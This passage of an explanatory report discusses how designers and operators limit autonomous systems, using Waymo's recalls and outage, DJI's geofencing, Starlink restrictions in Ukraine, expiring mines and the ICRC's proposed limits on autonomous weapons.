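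If these assumptions hold, the robot will stay inside the boundary however badly the main controller behaves. The main attraction of Simplex is that this guarantee doesn't require anyone to verify the learned model.

The design is harder to apply to conditions that can't be marked on a map. Rain can reach the robot anywhere, so the margin has to be measured in rainfall instead of distance. Suppose the cameras become unreliable at 4 mm an hour, rainfall can increase by at most 0.5 mm an hour each minute, and the robot needs two minutes to reach a parking place. The robot should then head for the parking place when rainfall reaches 3 mm an hour. A sudden change, such as a burst water pipe, may come without warning and leave no useful margin.

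### Waymo's unplanned conditions

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs robotaxis in several American cities. Its cars have no driver to take over, so they have to notice unsuitable conditions and respond to them, sometimes with help from remote staff. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 tested this ability inside Waymo's service areas.

In one case, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. According to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), the flood swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later. Slowing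 down was the wrong response because the danger came from the depth of the water.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, it began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when the risk of flooding was high. This interim remedy checked stated conditions before a car reached the water, but did not change how the car responded to water. Waymo could restrict the whole fleet that day because it owns all the cars.

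Freeway roadworks were harder to recognise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better detection alone would not have prevented any incidents caused by those priorities.

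Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in one of these zones. Waymo also improved its identification of closures planned in advance. The Phoenix closures were of this kind, so a list of them could in principle have kept the cars away without requiring them to read the signs.

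A list does not include unplanned closures. On 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles holding back freeway traffic, a day after three others had entered a construction zone, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

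California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones. The department noted that these incidents followed corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy that would let the cars return to freeways.

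Cars can also end a safe stop too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, and that most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said it was in place. It also describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A fallback therefore needs a condition for restarting that isn't met just because the car has lost sight of its reason for stopping.

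Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could be true even if the cars handle floods and closed lanes badly, because they encounter these so rarely that failures there have little effect on the average.

### When stopping is the hazard

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

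Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo doesn't report how many cars got stuck, so the 7,000 crossings don't give a success rate.

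A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Each car may be following its instructions correctly, and its sensors can't measure the queue. The delivery robot's envelope requires that a remote operator can take over within 30 seconds. The robotaxis would have stopped meeting a similar requirement as the queue grew, which could have prompted Waymo to withdraw cars before they reached another dark junction.

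The event that makes a car need its fallback can also disable the fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire. Thieme and colleagues had similarly argued in 2023 that a blocked road can harm people who were never near the vehicle if it delays an evacuation or cuts off access to a hospital.

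The threshold formula assumed that stopping costs nothing when the setting really is unsuitable. If stopping there costs T, the expected cost of stopping becomes (1 − p)S + pT, and the system should stop when

p > S / (S + H − T),

provided that H is greater than T. With S = 1, H = 99 and T = 90, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If T is as large as H or larger, stopping is never the cheaper choice, however certain the monitor is. A drone over a crowd is in roughly this position if its only way to stop is to cut its motors.

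The harm caused by stopping also depends on what other machines are doing. One robotaxi stopped on a wide street is a nuisance, but fifty may block a whole neighbourhood. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, observed that some of the stopped cars were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the streets might require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the software and remote staff handle each car separately.

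During the outage, Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It later began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce the number of requests for human checks, which makes sense if the queue means each request delays a car for longer. But it also means fewer human checks at junctions where the lights are out and police officers may be directing traffic by hand.

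Where a machine stops also matters. Thieme and colleagues suggest that the robotaxis that blocked a San Francisco street in 2022 would have caused less disruption if they could have driven to a parking space first. A designer can plan for this by letting a machine move on only if it can reach its next stopping place. The delivery robot, for example, could be allowed to enter a road crossing only if the pavement on the far side is clear and it has enough battery to get there. If a sudden shower began while it was crossing, the robot could reach the other side before parking, though a motor failure could still strand it in the road.

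## Can designers lock a system to certain places, times or tasks?

Designers can build in a technical lock that prevents a system from running outside set places, times or tasks. The Greens, for example, proposed a lock to stop mowers in Germany from running at night. A lock is an option for designers who don't want to rely on the system's response to a hazard or on the user heeding a warning, since a robotaxi may detect a flood and respond wrongly, and a driver may ignore a warning about crossing traffic. Unlike a limit that a commander or user chooses for one mission, a lock is meant to hold even if the user wants to lift it.

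A lock checks a date, position or other condition that usually goes along with a suitable setting but is easier to measure than suitability itself. A mower that stopped at 21:00 every day would protect hedgehogs in June but run in the dark on a December evening. To follow Mainz's rule, it would need the date and its location so it could calculate sunset and sunrise.

### How the locks work

A geographic lock compares the machine's position with a stored map of permitted or forbidden areas, so both the map and the position must be accurate. If a satellite receiver can be wrong by 5 metres, the designer has to move the boundary in by 5 metres on every side to be sure the machine stays inside. A lawn of 200 by 100 metres then shrinks to 190 by 90, a loss of 14.5%. A garden of 20 by 10 metres would have no permitted area left, so a mower there needs something more precise, such as a buried wire.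 False satellite signals can also give a machine the wrong position, which may let it run in a forbidden area or stop it in a permitted one.

An expiry lock disables the machine after a set time, using either a timer or an essential part that runs out. It needs no map, connection or cooperation from the owner. It fails if someone can reset the timer or if the part lasts longer than the designer expected. It also disables the machine whether or not the job is finished.

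A designer can require a valid activation code before a machine will start, but if every machine uses the same code, a single leak unlocks them all. The designer could instead issue a permit such as "robot 17, campus B, until 30 June" and sign it digitally with a secret key. The robot checks the signature with a public key. Someone who steals the robot and takes it apart can't use that public key to create a new permit, but they may still be able to use the current permit until it expires, or replace the software that checks it.

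Remote authorisation requires the machine to get permission from a server, either before each task or at regular intervals. The supplier can refuse permission as soon as an owner reports a theft, but a lost connection can also stop a lawful user. Longer permits reduce this problem but give a thief more time. For example, a robot that renews a 30-day permit every week has at least 23 days left when an outage begins, so it can keep working for that long. If the robot is stolen, the thief can keep using it for 23 to 30 days after the supplier stops renewing the permit.

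Finally, a designer can build hardware that can do only one task. A fuse, for example, can only break a circuit, and no software can change that. This kind of lock is hard to remove, but it restricts the task, not the setting. A landmine has only one function, but it performs that function wherever someone steps on it.

General-purpose computers offer no such protection. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Russian drone carrying an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computing module, chose its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in July 2026. A chip that could only run a mower would have been useless in that drone. However, a manufacturer of such chips would need a different one for every product, and might be unable to correct a design error after selling them.

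### Mines that expire

In 1996, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed rules on expiring mines in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, usually called Amended Protocol II. The mines it covers include "remotely-delivered" ones, which armies scatter from aircraft or fire from artillery. It is harder to record exactly where each of these lands because nobody places them by hand.

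Every remotely delivered anti-personnel mine must have two mechanisms. One makes the mine destroy itself. The other is a backup that makes the mine inoperable by irreversibly exhausting a part it needs, such as a battery. The protocol sets two limits:

- At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- At most one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

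Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate. At least 9,000 should destroy themselves within 30 days, leaving at most 1,000, some of which may already be inoperable. After 120 days, at most 10 of the original 10,000 should still work.

If exactly 1,000 mines never destroy themselves, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. In general, if a fraction s of the mines fail to destroy themselves and the backup fails in a fraction d of those, the rule requires

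s × d ≤ 0.001.

With s = 0.1, d can be at most 0.01. A manufacturer can't reliably work out d by testing the backup on undamaged mines, because one accident may break both mechanisms. If a hard landing broke both mechanisms in 0.5% of the mines but left the trigger working, 50 mines would still be active after 120 days, five times the limit. A mine that needs battery power to explode is safer in this respect, since a flat battery disables it even if the timer has failed.

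The 990 deactivated mines may still be in the ground, full of explosive. People clearing the field can't easily tell them from the 10 live ones, so they have to treat all 1,000 as dangerous. The protocol also bans mines with an anti-tampering device that keeps working after the mine itself has shut down.

These limits are design and construction standards, and they don't show how many mines fail in a real minefield. They also don't protect a farmer who steps on a mine on the third day. The protocol deals with that danger separately, for example by requiring effective advance warning to civilians unless circumstances do not permit it.

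The rules are weaker for remotely delivered mines aimed at vehicles, which need a similar pair of mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". The protocol gives no percentages for them. These mines should stop working when they no longer serve their military purpose. That condition is closer to what matters than a date, but it is much harder to build into a timer. For anti-personnel mines laid by other means, an army can either use mines that expire or put them in a fenced, marked area that soldiers monitor and later clear.

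The protocol came into force on 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty status record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*. States could postpone the expiry rules for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. During that time, their remotely delivered anti-personnel mines needed only one of the two mechanisms.

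### DJI's no-fly zones

In 2013 the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, introduced geofencing, which stopped its drones from flying in certain places, such as near airports. Kedmey (2015) reported that after a DJI drone crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, the company announced an update that would disable flights within 15.5 miles of central Washington. Pilots with permission to fly in a blocked zone could apply to DJI for a licence to unlock it.

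DJI replaced these blocks with warnings in the United States from 13 January 2025, after making similar changes in the UK and several EU countries in 2024 (DJI, 2025). The app now shows zones from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and alerts the pilot, but the drone can still take off.

DJI gave its reasons in *DJI's GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool*. Regulators hold the operator responsible, and none had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. They had instead introduced measures such as Remote ID, which makes drones broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. DJI's zones also didn't always match the FAA's. A pilot could get instant approval through the FAA's automated system but still have to wait for DJI to review the application by hand. These manual reviews delayed public-safety agencies doing life-saving work.

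The complaint about delays is persuasive, but it supports faster unlocking as much as removing the blocks. The lack of a legal requirement is weaker evidence, because regulators had less reason to require a lock that the largest manufacturer already fitted. Calling the old system purely educational is also odd, because it could keep a drone on the ground.

Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, who said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was especially concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Remote ID may help the police find such a pilot afterwards, but it doesn't keep the drone out of an aircraft's path. Pilots can switch Remote ID off on drones weighing less than 250 grams.

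Days before the change, a DJI drone of that size had damaged a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. The old system was still in force, so the collision shows, if anything, that the blocks didn't prevent every dangerous flight, not that removing them caused harm. DJI says there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the change there, but neither DJI nor the posts by Schulman that Engadget quotes give figures.

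Europe has since moved further towards official maps. From January 2026, DJI's drones with an EU classification use only the zones published by national authorities, according to benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA*. DJI's own zones had sometimes stopped pilots from taking off where flying was legal.

In the United States, a dispute about national security has overtaken the one about geofencing. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new foreign-made drones, though owners could keep flying the ones they had, according to Thubron's *The FCC just banned foreign-made drones from entering the US*. TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC* reports that the FCC later proposed taking previously approved models off sale too. Neither measure restores the geofencing blocks on drones people already own.

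### Starlink in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to control drones. Starlink isn't an autonomous system, but restricting the connection restricts any drone that depends on it. SpaceX provides a military version, Starshield, under contracts with the US government.

By early 2026, SpaceX had blocked Starlink inside Russia. The service still worked in much of occupied Ukraine, partly at Ukraine's request, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*. Russian troops there were also using it, despite American sanctions. Both armies were in the same area, so a geographic lock could not cut off one without cutting off the other.

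| Time in 2026 | Restriction | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Starlink terminals limited to 75 km/h, at Ukraine's request | Hindered Russian attack drones |
| From early February | Only approved terminals work in Ukraine, at Ukraine's request | Cut off Russian units and some Ukrainian ones |
| 14 to 24 October | Starshield connections drop above about 160 km/h | Hindered Ukrainian strike and interceptor drones |
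| From about 10 November | The same limit returns, by late November reportedly only over occupied territory | Hindered Ukrainian strikes and interceptions there |

The February measure was a "whitelist" of terminals that Ukraine had verified, and it depended on people registering in time. At first the list was updated only once a day, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* (2026). Kent, Vlasova and colleagues reported in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (2026) that one Ukrainian officer said the shutdown left two of her combat positions without communication. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister claimed that Russian command had collapsed, but several officers at the front told the Kyiv Independent that Russian assaults had continued, though more slowly in some places.

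A lock that takes effect in the middle of a task can create a new danger. The October limit came without warning. A Ukrainian corps said some connections dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of only 110 to 120 km/h, according to Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions*. The drones kept moving during these gaps but were harder to control.

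A drone's speed is also a poor guide to its purpose, since fast drones both attack Russian supply lines and protect Ukrainian cities from jet-powered drones. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) cites Ukrainian sources who say terminals need to work at 450 km/h or more to counter the jet-powered drones. The speed limit barely affected stationary terminals and short-range radio-controlled drones. Starlink limits also can't stop Ukraine's long-range drones from hitting oil refineries inside Russia, since these drones use other means of communication.

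It is unclear who ordered the limits. Musk first said that the US government controlled Starshield and decided any restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026). President Trump denied making the decision. When full speed returned in October, Musk wrote that SpaceX had "simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, 2026). He argued that Ukraine had broken them by using a civilian system for lethal attacks. In November, SpaceX denied that anything had changed.

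Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rejected that denial because Ukraine's daily connection tests kept giving the same result. He also objected to the boundary itself because he thought limiting the service over occupied territory partly recognised that territory as not Ukrainian, according to Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*. SpaceX may not have intended this, but anyone who draws a geographic lock through disputed land has to choose a boundary. The limit was still in place in early December.

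### Can people remove or deceive a lock?

People do bypass locks. In October 2026, DJI warned about a pirated copy of its flight app that lets drones take off in blocked zones and switches off Remote ID (Seyfferth, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*, 2026). For autonomous weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2025) lists hacking and deceptive signals among the dangers to civilians.

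A designer can make these limits harder to remove by building the check into the machine instead of a separate app, and by making the machine reject software without a valid signature. The signature requirement also prevents honest owners from repairing or adapting the software themselves, and leaves them dependent on the manufacturer for updates. Neither measure helps if the user controls all of the software, as with an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

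A drone could make its position harder to fake by checking its satellite receiver against its motion sensors and a camera's view of the ground. Extra sensors add weight and cost. The designer must also decide what the drone does when the readings disagree, because an attacker who jams the satellite signal can stop lawful flights if the drone stays on the ground, or defeat the lock if it takes off anyway.

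A lock that experts can remove may still be worthwhile if most dangerous uses are mistakes. Suppose that 90 of every 100 flights into a forbidden zone are accidental, and that every deliberate intruder removes the lock. The lock still prevents 90% of the flights. It may prevent a much smaller share of the harm, because someone who plans an attack can do more damage than someone who enters the zone by mistake.

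### Can rescuers get through?

A lock that keeps drones away from a wildfire can also keep out a fire brigade's drone looking for survivors. DJI could reduce the delay it complained about by accepting the FAA's instant approvals automatically. Pilots would then need to apply only once, but DJI's and the FAA's computer systems would both have to work during the emergency.

Fire brigades could instead hold standing permits that work without a connection, which would help in disasters that disable the phone network, as San Francisco's power cut did. However, a thief who steals one of their drones gets the permit too. Shorter permits limit how long the thief can use it, but they are more likely to expire when the brigade needs them.

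Designers could also add an emergency override that any pilot can use, with the drone recording who used it and why. This would help an unregistered volunteer, but anyone willing to lie could use it too, and investigators could act only after the flight. An override therefore makes more sense where a mistaken flight is usually harmless than beside a busy runway.

### What if the supplier misuses the lock?

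The whitelist in February and the speed limit in October both depended on SpaceX's ability to restrict terminals it had already supplied. Ukraine had asked for the whitelist, but it suffered from the speed limit. Trusting the supplier isn't enough to ensure that it uses this power only in ways that help the buyer, particularly if, as with Starshield, it isn't clear who is giving the orders.

A mine's timer avoids this problem because nobody controls it after the mine lands, but this also means nobody can switch the mine off early if the fighting ends. Official maps, like those DJI now uses in Europe, move decisions about zones from the company to a public authority. Users can then complain to that authority, but they depend on it to keep the map up to date. The company still controls the software that reads the map.

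A contract could require advance notice of any new restriction and a record of who ordered it. Notice would give a drone unit time to change its plans, but it would also give hostile users time to prepare. A contract also would not stop a supplier willing to break it or a government able to overrule it.

A stronger technical design would require both the supplier and the buyer to sign any new restriction before the terminals accepted it, so neither could impose a limit alone. But urgent changes would be slower. If each party independently answers an urgent request within an hour 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time. The supplier could keep the power to cut off individual terminals that their owners report stolen, and need the buyer's signature only for limits on whole areas or speeds. A supplier acting in bad faith could still label lawful terminals as stolen, but it would have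 to do so one by one, and each owner would know the label was false.

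## What limits can operators set for each use?

A designer's lock applies to every use of the machine, but some relevant facts only become known on the day of use. The designer of the campus delivery robot can map 14 paths and test the robot on each, but can't know that hundreds of families will be standing on path 6 after next summer's graduation. The university can know this and close the path to the robot for the afternoon.

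An operator constraint is a limit that an operator sets for one use of a system. It might cover the area, the duration, the number of actions or, for a software agent, the permitted commands. Operators can also choose how closely to supervise, as Patriot crews do when they select an operating mode. These limits should narrow the designer's envelope and never widen it. If nobody has tested the robot on ice, the university's permission to use it there for one afternoon doesn't make that use safe.

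Weapons are the most developed case, because the law of war already requires people to judge each attack by its circumstances.

### Judging a strike in advance

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after somebody activates it. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activates it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when, or where.

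This is hard to reconcile with three rules of war. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Under proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to minimise harm to civilians, and to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

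Whether a person or object may be attacked depends on circumstances. A hotel is a civilian building, but it can become a military objective while troops are staying there. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base loses protection from attack if he does it to help the enemy, but not if he does it for personal gain. Some states treat a white flag as a surrender, and others as a request to talk. The ICRC argues that nobody can reduce such judgements to numbers in a target profile, and that the law requires humans to make them in any case.

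A soldier with a rifle can make these judgements just before firing, but with an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may be to activate it. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. At that point, the commander has to judge every strike the weapon might make in its area while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

The ICRC acknowledges that people disagree about when an attack begins. But if an attack began only when the weapon found a target, the law would require a judgement at a moment when no human was making one. The ICRC's reading avoids this problem, but it gives the commander a task they can manage only if the weapon has few possible strikes.

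The law also assesses a weapon separately from its use. A weapon is unlawful by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. One that passes this test can still be unlawful to use in particular circumstances. For example, a weapon that recognises a type of troop carrier may be acceptable in an empty desert, but activating it where civilian vehicles are likely to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons before adopting them. Since these reviews consider normal or expected use, they can't replace the commander's assessment.

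### The ICRC's proposed limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people directly. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons within the following limits.

| Limit | Proposal | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships | A hotel or lorry stops being a military objective after activation |
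| Duration | A limited period of operation | Circumstances change before the strike |
| Area | A limited geographic area | A larger area contains more people and objects that could trigger a strike |
| Scale | A limited number of strikes, among other things | The commander has too many possible outcomes to assess |
| Situation | Only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | The weapon hits civilians or civilian property |
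| Supervision | A user can intervene and switch the weapon off, as far as this is feasible | Nobody can cancel an attack that has become unlawful |

If supervision isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself, as some mines already do.

The proposal contains no figures for duration, area or number of strikes. This lets commanders adapt the limits to each mission, but they could also comply by setting a limit as loose as 500 square kilometres for three days. Treaties can be more specific. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single object.

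According to the ICRC's account of October 2025, the proposed limits are close to what armed forces were already doing. They generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons operated where there were no civilians, or where barriers or other measures kept civilians out. Many were fixed in one place, and almost all had an operator who watched in real time and could intervene. Mines were the main exception. The ICRC gives no counts for "most" or "almost all", so it is hard to tell how many weapons fell outside the pattern.

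It also warned that this restraint was weakening as armed forces added AI to targeting, developed swarms and widened the range of targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a possible example, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. The V2U is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target. It can reportedly select and attack targets by itself even when jamming prevents radio control, and nobody could then supervise it live.

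Other armed forces have used less autonomy than their weapons allow. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023, Anduril's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. That is an operator constraint, so a policy change could remove it without changing the drone.

American policy may be moving in that direction. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both could be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing current practice.

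### The American directive

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

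The Department of Defense's earlier version had a similar rule for time but not for area. In a line-by-line comparison, Scharre (2023) notes that the new version added the rule for area but weakened the requirement. The earlier version said that testing and training would "ensure" these results.

The rule sensibly requires the designer to build a weapon that can obey limits on time and place, and the commander to choose those limits. But it doesn't require the limits to be narrow. A weapon that searched a whole province for a week would comply if that was what the commander intended, although the commander would still have to obey the law of war.

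Time and position are also the easiest conditions for a weapon to monitor. The directive's "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" could include the absence of civilians, but a breach of that constraint would be much harder for a weapon to detect.

Some controls apply before any commander receives the weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before the armed forces field them. A modified weapon needs a new review if its intended environment or targets differ substantially from those already approved. Exempt weapons include supervised ones that defend an occupied base or a crewed vehicle by striking objects such as incoming missiles. The directive doesn't cover mines.

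Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials could still waive some reviews and that key terms remained ambiguous. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version of the directive, said that it doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. The directive therefore sets procedures, and how restrictive it is depends on the officials who apply it.

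The 2023 text may already be out of date. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year.

### How the limits age during a mission

Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that its reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover.

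Suppose there were eight tanks in a field, no civilians nearby, and a flight time of ten minutes. The commander sets these limits:

- **Targets:** only this type of tank.
- **Area:** within 3 km of the field.
- **Scale:** at most eight strikes.
- **Duration:** 30 minutes from launch.
- **Situation:** no civilians in the area.
- **Supervision:** an operator watches video from the drones.

These limits suit the scene the reconnaissance drone saw. The table shows how quickly that scene could change if the tanks can travel at 30 km/h and an average of one civilian vehicle enters the area each hour.

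| Minutes since the sighting | Farthest a tank could be | Area it could be in | Chance that no civilian vehicle has entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 km | 3 km² | 97% |
| 10 | 5 km | 79 km² | 85% |
| 20 (launch) | 10 km | 314 km² | 72% |
| 30 (arrival) | 15 km | 707 km² | 61% |
| 50 (time limit) | 25 km | 1,963 km² | 43% |

The area a tank could be in is π(vt)², where v is its speed and t is the time since the sighting, so doubling the delay quadruples the area. By the time the swarm arrives, the commander's 28 km² circle covers only 4% of the area the tanks could have reached, although tanks looking for cover probably won't have gone that far. The commander could draw a larger circle to keep the tanks inside it, but that would include more roads and put more civilians at risk.

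The last column assumes that civilian vehicles arrive independently at an average rate λ. The chance that none has entered after time t is e^(−λt). A commander who wants this chance to be at least q must therefore finish within

t = −ln(q) / λ.

For a 95% chance and one vehicle an hour, this is about three minutes. It is 74 minutes if one vehicle a day enters the area, and three seconds on a town road with one vehicle a minute. A designer can't choose one duration that suits all three places. The commander can do better, but only with an estimate of that day's traffic, which a local market or an evacuation could make badly wrong. The formula also leaves out civilians who were already in the area but whom the reconnaissance drone failed to see.

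The duration limit also has a flaw, because the commander counted the 30 minutes from the launch. The sighting was already 20 minutes old by then, so the swarm could still strike 50 minutes after anyone had checked the field. If the commander had counted from the sighting, the time would have run out just as the swarm arrived, and the brigade would have had to check the field again before attacking.

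The limit on targets stays valid longest. The ICRC prefers targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a tank will still be a military object after 50 minutes. If the swarm were targeting lorries that soldiers had borrowed, those lorries might be carrying refugees an hour later. Even with tanks, the people inside can change status without changing the target profile, for example by trying to surrender.

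The cap on strikes prevents the swarm from hitting more than eight objects, however old the information is. But the commander chose eight because there were eight tanks. If five have left, the swarm has five spare strikes, which it could use on other objects it mistakes for tanks.

The military advantage can also shrink. If the brigade wanted to stop the tanks from reaching a bridge and the tanks have since turned back, destroying them may now justify less civilian harm than the commander accepted at launch, even if no civilians have moved.

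Live supervision can compensate for an old sighting. If an operator sees the tank and its surroundings on video ten seconds before the strike, it matters much less that the original sighting was 30 minutes old. But if jamming cuts off the video and the swarm continues, the only remaining limits are those based on the old sighting, and nobody can check whether they still fit the situation.

A weapon's legal category may even change over time. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and "a particular formation of enemy tanks" can be such a group. A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need the senior review. But once the formation has scattered and the swarm is searching for single tanks, the swarm is arguably selecting the targets itself, which would make it autonomous. According to Just Security, it is unclear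 whether the commander who approved the original target could then be held responsible for an unlawful strike.

### The case for flexibility

At the 2021 review conference, Russia did not want to accept binding limits in advance, and the United States preferred a non-binding text that would clarify what international law requires, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

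One argument for this position is that existing law already covers these weapons. The ICRC agrees that the law covers them, and says a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. If so, a treaty would add few restrictions for states that follow the law carefully, and states that don't might ignore the treaty too.

Another argument is that the right amount of control varies too much to fix in advance. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called this wording deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the environment. The tank mission partly supports this argument, because the permissible delay ranged from three seconds to 74 minutes for the same weapon. A treaty that allowed every weapon a ten-minute delay would be too strict at sea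 and too lax in a town.

However, this is an argument against fixed numbers, and the ICRC hasn't proposed any for duration. A treaty could require commanders to choose their own time limit and justify it by the conditions they expect.

The argument is stronger against the ICRC's fixed rules. Taken literally, a rule limiting autonomous weapons to places without civilians would ban an automatic system that shoots down rockets over a city, even though it is meant to protect the people below. Such a system can still endanger people, because debris falls and the system may mistake an airliner for a missile. But a commander would have to compare these dangers with those of letting the rockets land, and a flat ban would prevent the comparison.

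The ICRC's main reply is that states disagree about which limits existing law requires, so an agreed text would make their duties clearer. Designers especially need that clarity. A company that knows only that its weapon must allow "appropriate" judgement can't tell whether it has to fit a timer, a boundary and an off switch. It may leave them out to save money or win a contract, and the commander then can't impose limits that depend on them.

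The ICRC also argues for acting early. It points out that states banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had fielded them, whereas military powers already using anti-personnel mines have been reluctant to give them up. If reports about the V2U are accurate, it may already be too late to act before anyone uses such weapons.

### The Geneva talks

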